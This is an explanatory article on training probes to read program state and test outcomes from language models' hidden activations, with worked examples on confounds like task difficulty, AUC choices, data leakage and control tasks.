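# Reading program state from a language model's hidden activations: how probes are trained and what misleads them

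## Program state and the other signals in a hidden state

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds. A researcher records the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, then trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the input from those numbers alone. When the network is a language model and the input is a program, the fact might be a variable's value at a certain line, or whether the code passes its tests.

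Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a loop, often fail, and a failed run can use a lot of time and computation before anyone knows the outcome. Reading from the model's hidden activations whether the code currently works would help identify these runs sooner. But those activations also hold other information, and a probe can score well by detecting that information instead of program state.

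### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, then transforms each vector separately.

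Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

so that after twenty layers it is the original token vector plus forty updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the content of the stream at one token position after one layer. Researchers often read it at the last token of a prompt, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives the reason: attention has given that position access to every earlier token, and the model produces the next token from it.

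Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream also has limited space. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every neuron writes to the stream. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats this as a hypothesis because the evidence for it has other possible explanations.

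Nothing in the residual stream ties a feature to a single coordinate, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 1,307, for example, to represent "the tests pass". If the hidden state contains that information, it probably lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates, and other information overlaps with it.

### Program state and program property

Take a short Python function that should return an average, with a bug in it:

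```python
1  def mean(xs):
2      total = sum(xs)
3      n = len(xs) - 1
4      return total / n
```

Suppose someone calls `mean([2, 4, 6])`. After line 3, `total` is 12 and `n` is 2. These values are part of the program state, which is what is true of a program at one point in its execution. The state depends on the line and the input. With the input `[5]`, `n` is 0 after line 3, and line 4 raises a division-by-zero error.

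A program property is a fact about a whole version of the program. This version parses, because Python accepts it as valid code. If the project's only test is `mean([2, 4, 6]) == 4`, the version fails its tests, because the function returns 6. Deleting `- 1` from line 3 creates a new version, for which the property "passes its tests" is true. This property also depends on which tests the project has. If the only test were `mean([0, 0]) == 0`, the buggy version would pass.

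The state and the property are connected, since the wrong value of `n` makes the test fail. But a model could represent one without the other. For example, its hidden states might encode that the function fails, because terminal output showed the failure, without encoding the value of `n`.

### What else the same vector carries

In one example, a coding agent is in the middle of this repair. The user has asked why the averages in a report look too high. The agent has opened the file, run the test and got "1 failed". It has since deleted `- 1` and is writing a message about the change, but it has not rerun the test. A researcher takes the hidden state at the last token of that message and tries to read from it whether the current version passes. The right answer is yes. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) study this kind of situation in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* and describe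 the information about the program as "tangled with other signals" from the task and the conversation.

The printed test output is one of those signals, and here it is out of date. A probe that has learned to pick up the word "failed" from earlier in the conversation will be wrong in this case, though it will be right in many others. Such output is usually present. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 67,074 runs of one coding agent and found that among runs still going after 20,000 tokens, 87.51% had already run a test command, while only 32.80% had edited any code. The user's request is another signal, since a complaint about wrong averages is evidence that the original code had a bug.

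The vector also carries information about how hard the task is, even before the model has written a word. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, using school math competition problems whose difficulty for human students was known. The probes' difficulty ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.15 for question length and 0.72 to 0.74 for a model based on the question's words. Averaging is an easy task and most attempts at it will succeed, so a probe could predict success from the task's difficulty alone.

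Hidden states also carry information about position and length. The hidden state of the 30,000th token differs from that of the 300th partly because of its position, and this information is not stored in one place. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports an attempt to remove it from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. Deleting the one direction that best predicted position lowered the measured leakage of position by 3%, while switching off 52 attention heads at random lowered it by 17%. A hidden state can also help predict how much text is still to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted the length of a model's answer from the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the best constant guess.

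Finally, the hidden state may carry something like an estimate of whether the model's own work is correct. On the same competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues could also predict how often each model would get the answer right, though less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. These forecasts differed from human difficulty and were better at predicting the model's failures. They were made before any answer existed, so they reflect at most an estimate of the model's chances, but a similar signal might follow a finished edit. That signal would often match the test results, but when a model is confident about a bad patch, a probe that had learned to read confidence would wrongly predict that the patch works.

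All of these are nuisance signals, meaning information in the hidden state other than the property sought. Most nuisance signals do no harm, because they don't help a probe predict the label. A nuisance signal that correlates with the label in the data is a confound, and it lets a probe score well without reading the property at all. Whether a signal is a confound therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the model. For example, printed test output is a strong confound in a dataset where agents test after every edit, but it isn't a confound where agents never run tests.

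### What a probe is, and what its success licenses

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from a language model's hidden states, while keeping the language model itself frozen, or unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score as a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant. Training finds weights that separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training.

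The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied networks that classify images. It compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to take readings without influencing it. Language researchers had already begun similar work, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Köhn (2015) and Gupta et al. (2015) trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) did the same with the hidden states of a translation system. Code suits the method unusually well because researchers can get labels by running a program and recording its variables, or by running tests on each version and recording the results. A label such as "this word is a noun", by contrast, depends on a grammarian's scheme and often on human annotation. Running programs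 can produce millions of exact labels, although those based on test results reflect only what the tests check.

If a probe predicts the label well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the label that a classifier of that kind can recover. In one sense, that information may have been there before the first layer did anything, since a prompt that contains the whole of `mean` and its input already determines the value of `n`. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the same image file. The bytes contain all the information in the picture, but nobody could quickly spot the lion from them. A linear probe measures whether the network has put the information into a form that is easy to read. This measurement needs a baseline, because even an untrained network can make the information easier to read. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits,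 random, untrained layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Later researchers added control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

A probe's success does not establish that the model uses the information. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its score does not measure what the model does next. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

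Two results from 2026 show that a good probe score does not establish whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. Merzouk and colleagues added their length direction to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which made the answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* reports a similar test on a Qwen model with a direction for problem difficulty, which probes could decode at every layer. Pushing the hidden states along that direction changed the probe's readings in later layers but did not change the length of the model's reasoning.

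A probe's failure is even weaker evidence than its success. Barez and colleagues note that a low score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is present in a form the probe is too simple to read.

### AUC, pooled and within one task

Researchers usually score a yes-or-no probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading here because if 92% of versions parse, a probe that always predicts "parses" is right 92% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

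The choice of pairs strongly affects the comparison. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at an easy task and one at a hard task, and two probes score each attempt's chance of passing. One probe reads only the task's difficulty, while the other reads something about the code.

| Attempt | Task | Tests | Difficulty probe | Code probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | pass | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | easy | pass | 0.8 | 0.7 |
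| 3 | easy | fail | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | hard | fail | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Pooled AUC compares every passing attempt with every failing one, regardless of task, which gives four pairs here. The difficulty probe scores both attempts equally in the two pairs that involve attempt 3 and ranks the two pairs that involve attempt 4 correctly, so its pooled AUC is (½ + ½ + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The code probe ranks three pairs correctly but puts attempt 4 above attempt 2, so its pooled AUC is also 0.75.

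Within-task AUC uses only the pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. Attempts 1 and 3 form one such pair, and attempts 2 and 3 form the other. The hard task contributes no pairs because it has no passing attempt. On these two pairs, the difficulty probe scores 0.5, which is chance, and the code probe scores 1.

The two measures fit together in a formula that Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, use to take published scores apart:

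pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUC

w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, and "cross-task" covers all other pairs. In the toy example, w is one half. In real collections with hundreds or thousands of tasks, it is tiny: Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found values of 0.00068 and 0.000034 in two sets of coding-agent runs. Pooled AUC in such a set almost entirely compares tasks with each other, so a probe could lose all ability to tell good attempts from bad ones on the same task without visibly changing the pooled AUC.

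With one attempt per task, w is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) concludes that even a high pooled score from such data cannot by itself show that a predictor has any information about the attempt. For example, a probe trained by Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 in predicting which programming problems a small Qwen model would solve within five tries, using only the prompt, before the model had written any code. That score is useful as a measure of how well the probe forecasts which problems are hard for that model, but it contains no information about any particular program.

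Within-task AUC controls for what all attempts at a task share, mainly the request and the difficulty, but not for signals that differ between attempts. Two attempts to repair `mean` may differ in length, in the test output seen so far and in the model's confidence, and a probe can use any of these to rank them correctly.

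## How a linear probe is trained and what it does with mixed signals

To train a probe, a researcher runs programs to get labels, picks a token and a layer to read, rescales the hidden states and fits the weights. The researcher then scores the probe on tasks that weren't used for fitting. Nuisance signals can enter at almost every step.

### Labels from running the program

Silva and colleagues ran coding agents built on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-Bench-Verified (500 repair tasks from real Python projects) and SWE-Bench-Pro (731 tasks in several languages). The agents made up to ten attempts per task, producing 22,714 trajectories. Each time an agent changed the code, the researchers saved the new version and gave it four yes-or-no labels: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than the starting code,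 and whether it breaks a test that the starting code passed.

Each token's label depends only on the code on disk, so the label stays the same from one edit until the next. In the repair of `mean`, every token the agent writes before deleting `- 1` is labeled "fails", even where the agent has already explained the right fix. Every token after the deletion is labeled "passes", even though the agent has not rerun the test.

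It also means the data contain far fewer independent examples than rows. Silva and colleagues stored 22.4 million hidden states, but these cover only 79,480 edits and 22,714 starting versions, so about 220 hidden states share each label. Treating every row as independent would make the error bars much too narrow. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who reused these trajectories, computed their error bars by resampling whole tasks.

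### Choosing the token and the layer

Which token to probe depends on the question. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a small Qwen model's hidden states predict success before it writes anything, by reading the last token of the prompt for 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Silva and colleagues wanted to follow the code through a whole run, so they kept every fifth token of the agent's own text.

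A probe on finished code commonly reads either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens of the response. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by having a probe pick the correct program out of four candidates. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries, averaging raised accuracy for OpenCoder-8B from 48.6% to 74.8%. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained functions, averaging lowered accuracy for Mistral-7B from 64.6% to 49.8%. Neither choice is a safe default, and a researcher who tries only one may wrongly conclude that the information is missing.

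One easy mistake is to pick a point defined by the run's final length, such as "a quarter of the way through the run", because nobody knows that length while the agent is working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a failure predictor that reads the agent's actions scored 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn that showed it about as much of the run. Another easy mistake is to feed the model slightly different text from what it normally sees. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice for Mistral-7B. The probe scored 0.53, close to chance, and correcting the error changed both the score and the choice of layer.

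Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they train a separate probe at each of several layers and compare them. Silva and colleagues tried five of 40 layers, and Di Cicco tried the last eight of 36. This comparison needs its own data, as explained below.

### Fitting the weights

The coordinates of a hidden state can differ widely in scale, so Di Cicco first standardized them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. He then compressed the 2,560 coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance. He computed the means, standard deviations and directions from the training data only.

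The usual next step is **logistic regression**, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that minimize

−(1/n) Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. Some limit on the weights is necessary because Di Cicco had about 355 training tasks and 2,560 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, some set of weights can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

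The penalty also affects which signal the probe uses. A signal that moves the hidden state a long way needs only a small weight to change the score, so it incurs only a small penalty. If task difficulty moves the hidden state further than program state does, a strong penalty makes the probe rely more on difficulty. One remedy is whitening, which changes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested this on image and text data, such as photographs in which the type of bird is usually correlated with the background, and recommends whitening before fitting. It also notes that the features easiest for a probe to use are not necessarily the misleading ones.

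The **mean difference** needs no fitting at all. With μ₊ as the average hidden state of the passing programs and μ₋ as the average for the failing ones,

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The mean-difference direction includes every property that differs on average between the two groups, in proportion to the size of the difference. If passing programs tend to come from easy tasks, the direction also includes task difficulty. A nuisance signal that is equally common in both groups cancels out of the direction, though it can still disturb individual scores. As the L2 penalty in logistic regression becomes very strong, its weights approach this same direction.

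The **first principal component of pair differences** starts from pairs of one passing and one failing program. For each pair j, the researcher subtracts one hidden state from the other to get a difference dⱼ, and then finds

v = the unit vector that maximizes Σ ( v·(dⱼ − d̄) )²

where d̄ is the average difference. This keeps only the largest source of variation among the pairs. If that source is correctness, everything else drops away. If it is length or formatting, Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the correctness signal lies along one of the discarded directions and is lost. (In their own comparison on code, the mean difference did better on both benchmarks.) The order of subtraction matters too. If it is always passing minus failing, removing d̄ removes the average effect of passing, so the order should vary at random from pair to pair. The component's sign is then arbitrary, and a few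 labeled examples settle it.

The **whitened direction** corrects the mean difference for noise:

w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

S is the within-class covariance, which records how much each coordinate varies, and how the coordinates vary together, among programs with the same label. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of S shrinks the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons other than the label. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, proves that logistic regression finds the same direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and data are unlimited. According to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), this direction matches that of the plain mean difference only if the mean difference is an eigenvector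 of S, which means that multiplying it by S changes its length but not its direction. Estimating S takes a lot of data, since it has about 2.1 million distinct entries for the 2,048 coordinates of Silva and colleagues' models.

### Testing on unseen tasks

When a dataset holds ten attempts at each task, a random split puts attempts at the same task in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by recognizing the task and predicting its most common answer from training. Tasks are easy to recognize from hidden states. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used hidden states to identify which code repository an agent was working in, with an AUC of up to 1.00. A grouped split prevents this problem by assigning all attempts at a task to either training or testing. Silva and colleagues split their data this way, and Di Cicco avoided the problem by using one attempt per task.

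The error can be large, as a study outside programming shows. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work, in which a probe predicted which of two replies people preferred with 84.5% accuracy. Each pair of replies had several rows of data, which were divided between the training and evaluation sets. Keeping each pair's rows together and fixing a separate error in how long texts were cut lowered the accuracy to about 61%.

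A leak can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a dataset in which every example has a near-copy with the opposite label. Under a random split, the probe gave test examples the labels of their near-copies in the training set and was right only 24% of the time at one layer. Accuracy was 56% with a split that kept each pair together.

Flexible probes may gain more than simpler methods when information leaks between the training and test sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examined detectors of false answers to questions about scientists, with several questions per scientist. For Mistral, a small neural network scored 0.87 under a random split and 0.68 when no scientist appeared in both sets. Another method, which does not train such a network, scored 0.85 under the random split and 0.82 when the scientists were kept separate.

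Sometimes the choice of split makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes for corrupted reasoning scored within 0.003 of each other under grouped and ordinary splits on all five models, but running the grouped split was the only way to find that out. The split can also affect results other than the headline score. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a random split left 97.6% of the validation examples sharing a problem with the training data, and the measured difference between two kinds of reasoning error was 0.085. Splitting by problem reduced that difference to 0.037.

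Grouping the train/test split by task prevents a probe from scoring well on the test set by memorizing particular tasks. The probe can still use general signs of difficulty, because the test tasks also range from easy to hard. Tasks from the same repository can also appear in both the training and test sets.

Choosing the layer with the best test score biases the reported score upward. Suppose that none of 40 layers contains any information about the label, and that chance moves each test score by about 0.03 around 0.5. If the layers' errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.56 on average. Real layers resemble one another, so the bias is usually smaller, but it does not disappear. The same bias arises when a researcher uses test results to choose the strength of the penalty or any other setting.

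Di Cicco's solution was nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing.
2. Divide the other 80% into five parts. For every combination of layer and penalty, train on four parts and score on the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Take the combination with the best average score and retrain it on the whole 80%.
4. Score it once on the tasks set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat everything with 50 different random splits and average the results.

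The procedure picked layer 30 in 16 of the 50 rounds, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, so the best layer was partly a matter of which tasks happened to be in the training set. The average AUC was 0.881, with a margin of 0.008. That margin describes the average over splits of the same 444 tasks, and a fresh set of problems could move the result by more. (Di Cicco also used residualization to test for the effect of prompt length.)

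Silva and colleagues also retrained each probe on randomly shuffled labels, a common check, and its AUC fell to about 0.50. This makes errors in the pipeline less likely, but it cannot expose a confound. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and difficulty as thoroughly as the link between the labels and the code, so the AUC of a probe that relied only on difficulty would also fall to about 0.50.

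### A worked example with two signals

A hidden state with only two coordinates is enough to show what the different formulas do with a confound. Let

h = p(1, 0) + q(0, 2) + noise

where p is +1 if the program passes and −1 if it fails, and q is +1 if the task is easy and −1 if it is hard. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1. Half the programs pass, half the tasks are easy, and p and q agree 80% of the time. All attempts at a task have the same q. The first coordinate therefore carries the program signal, and the second carries difficulty, which moves the hidden state twice as far.

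Among passing programs, 80% come from easy tasks, so the average q is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the average hidden state is (1, 1.2). For failing programs, the average hidden state is (−1, −1.2). The difference between these averages is (2, 2.4), which points in the same direction as (1, 1.2) and gives more weight to task difficulty than to whether the program passes.

The whitened direction also depends on S. Among programs with the same label, the first coordinate varies only through noise, with variance 1. The second also varies with difficulty, so its variance is 1 + 4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 3.56. The two do not vary together, so multiplying by the inverse of S divides each coordinate by its variance. That gives (2/1, 2.4/3.56), or about (2, 0.67), which points the same way as (1, 0.34). Difficulty still has some weight, but much less.

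To get the AUC of a direction (1, a), take one passing and one failing program at random. There are three cases:

- In 64% of pairs, the passing program comes from an easy task and the failing one from a hard task. The expected gap between their scores is 2 + 4a.
- In 32%, both tasks are equally difficult and the gap is 2.
- In 4%, the passing program comes from a hard task and the failing one from an easy task. The gap is 2 − 4a.

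The noise in the difference between two scores has standard deviation √(2(1 + a²)). The chance of ranking a pair correctly is therefore Φ(gap / √(2(1 + a²))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Pooled AUC averages this chance over the three cases, weighted by their shares. Within-task AUC uses only the equal-difficulty case, because two attempts at the same task always have the same q.

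| Probe | Direction | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| First principal component, random pairs | (1, 1.95) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Mean difference | (1, 1.2) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Whitened | (1, 0.34) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Program only | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The whitened direction has the best pooled score, but the probe that ignores difficulty reads the program best. On the common pairs, in which an easy task passes and a hard one fails, the whitened direction ranks 99% correctly, compared with 92% for the other probe. Its accuracy is only 67% on the rare pairs in which a hard task passes and an easy one fails, where the other probe still gets 92%. A reading of the code itself would be most useful on these rare pairs, because difficulty is misleading there.

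The whitened probe uses difficulty because difficulty helps predict which programs in this collection pass, and it is the right choice for anyone who only wants those predictions. Logistic regression with a weak penalty and plenty of data learns nearly the same direction. But the whitened probe's advantage depends on the correlation between difficulty and success. On new tasks where the two were unrelated, its pooled AUC would fall to 0.87 and that of the mean difference to 0.68, while the program-only probe would stay at 0.92.

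The same trade-off affects tuning. Di Cicco chose probe settings by validation AUC over many tasks, as did Silva and colleagues. In the example, a researcher who compared the five probes this way would choose the whitened one. Choosing a layer this way can go wrong for the same reason, since the selected layer may be the one where difficulty and program state together give the best forecast.

Pairing a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task would solve the problem in this example. Both hidden states in a pair then contain the same difficulty signal, and subtraction removes it. The mean difference becomes (2, 0), the first principal component also points along the first coordinate, and both probes score 0.92 on both measures. However, pairing leaves less data, since it can only use tasks with at least one success and one failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues counted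 203 such tasks out of 500 for Laguna and 174 for Qwen in Silva and colleagues' runs on SWE-Bench-Verified. Like within-task AUC, pairing does not control for signals that differ between attempts at the same task.

### Why the signals overlap in real models

The program and difficulty directions in the example were at right angles, which made them easier to separate. In a real model they probably are not, if the superposition hypothesis is right. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that if a model represents more concepts as directions than it has dimensions, some of those directions must overlap. This is different from spreading a signal over many coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees. Every coordinate then responds to both features, but reversing the rotation separates them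 perfectly, which no rotation can do for features that overlap.

Correlated signals, such as difficulty and success, may be a special case. In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), correlated features tended to take perpendicular directions when the network had enough dimensions, and to take similar directions or merge when it did not. How far this applies to large language models is uncertain.

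Overlapping directions cause trouble even when the features are uncorrelated. If difficulty in the example lies along (1.2, 1.6) instead of (0, 2) and is unrelated to success, the mean difference is exactly the program direction, (1, 0). But difficulty also moves the first coordinate, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare, and the pooled AUC is 0.81. The whitened direction, (1, −0.54), raises the pooled AUC to 0.88 because its negative weight on the second coordinate subtracts part of the difficulty signal from the first. Within a task there is no difference in difficulty to subtract, so the second coordinate only adds noise, and AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89. *The Geometry of Truth* describes the same tilt in logistic regression, whose learned direction can turn away from the direction of truth to reduce interference from another feature.

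The second coordinate in this version contains no information about the program, yet it gets a substantial weight, so a large weight does not show that a coordinate stores program state. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem earlier in brain research (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, 2013). They constructed a case in which the best linear classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the condition as to the channel that has it. Adding the uninformative channel raised the correlation with the true label from 0.83 to 0.92 because it helped to cancel noise.

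Their remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single linear probe, this amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. In the overlapping example, the conversion turns (1, −0.54) back into the program direction, (1, 0). But it cannot separate correlated signals. For the whitened probe from the first example, it gives the mean difference, (1, 1.2), which still includes the difficulty signal.

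## Nonlinear probes and the risk that the probe runs the program itself

A linear probe is limited to a weighted sum, but a nonlinear probe first passes the hidden state through at least one layer of its own. With one hidden layer, its score is

score = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ has one row of weights for each hidden unit and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe find information that does not lie along a single direction, but it also lets the probe do calculations of its own. For code this is a serious problem, because the label is itself the result of a calculation, and the program's text is the recipe for it.

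Take a lamp that starts off, and a program of two instructions, each of which is either `flip` or `wait`. Suppose the hidden state records only the text: a is 1 if the first instruction is `flip` and 0 if it is `wait`, and b does the same for the second. The lamp ends up on if exactly one instruction is `flip`. If all four programs are equally common, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, whatever its weights. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can compute

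ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, so its AUC is 1. The model in this example has worked out nothing about the lamp. The probe learned from its labels what `flip` does, and then ran the program itself.

### What a lossless record contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave this problem a general form. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

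I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Processing a text cannot add information to it, so hidden states computed from a text S carry no more information about T than S does. If different texts also always produce different hidden states, the encoding is lossless. One could then in principle work back from the hidden states to the text, so they carry no less information either:

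I(T; R) = I(T; S)

As with `mean`, the text and input of a deterministic program determine its variables' values, so a lossless encoding of the text and input contains all the information about those values, even if the model never computes any of them.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the encoding was lossless. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for transformer language models and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from hidden activations. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two inputs with the same representation. Their proof covers networks with random starting weights as well as trained ones, so by this measure an untrained network contains as much information about a program as a trained one. The practical obstacle is computing the inverse efficiently, according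 to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). The theorem describes what a strong enough probe could recover, and a small probe may fall far short of that.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. A probe's average loss on new data is an upper bound on H(T | R), so a better probe gives a tighter estimate of the information. On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns to compute it. But they also accepted that researchers would then learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. Researchers who prefer simple probes usually want to know how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues left ease of extraction for others to define.

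Their own experiments showed why ease of extraction matters. They trained deep nonlinear probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and from fastText vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. In six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. In theory, BERT's hidden states cannot contain less of this information, so the probes had failed to extract some of it.

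### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was also part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always get tag 12, for example. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. (The shuffled labels that Silva and colleagues used are different, since they leave a probe nothing to learn.) Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

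selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and learned the random tags almost as well as the true ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

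A probe can appear successful but do no better on the real task than on the control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used nonlinear probes on six language models and measured how often the right answer was among a probe's top ten guesses. For the colors of objects, the probes scored 0.82 to 0.88 on the real task and 0.88 to 0.99 on the control task, and the control score was at least as high on every model. In another case, the real task scored 0.912 and the control 0.346, which is much better evidence of a nonlinear signal.

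However, control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a control task run on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The nonlinear probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one, and the linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%. A likely reason is that a probe must identify a word before it can look up the word's tag, and training makes words easier to identify. A model whose hidden states identify words very clearly will therefore lower a probe's selectivity, even if they also encode parts of speech very clearly.

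Pimentel and colleagues had a different objection. They argued that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favors ones that are bad at memorizing, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language.

### Why random labels miss the problem in code

When the label comes from running a program, testing whether a probe can memorize labels does not show whether it can run the program itself. A language with five instructions has 9,765,625 possible programs of ten instructions. Suppose a researcher gives each program a random label and tests the probe on programs it has not seen. No probe could beat chance, because nothing connects one program's label to another's. But a probe that runs programs itself could still score 100% on the real labels. Its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, would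 then be as high as possible, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the language model had computed the labels.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) object that a probe could learn to run programs itself because each instruction changes the state in a regular way, and random labels destroy that regularity. A better control would keep the labels just as regular but base them on rules the language model never learned.

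### The Karel experiment

Jin and Rinard built such a control for Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. Their version had an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. It had no loops or conditions, so each instruction produced exactly one new state.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text listed the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program. They then trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token. After training, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given before-and-after grids it had not seen. The training texts never showed the grids between the first instruction and the last.

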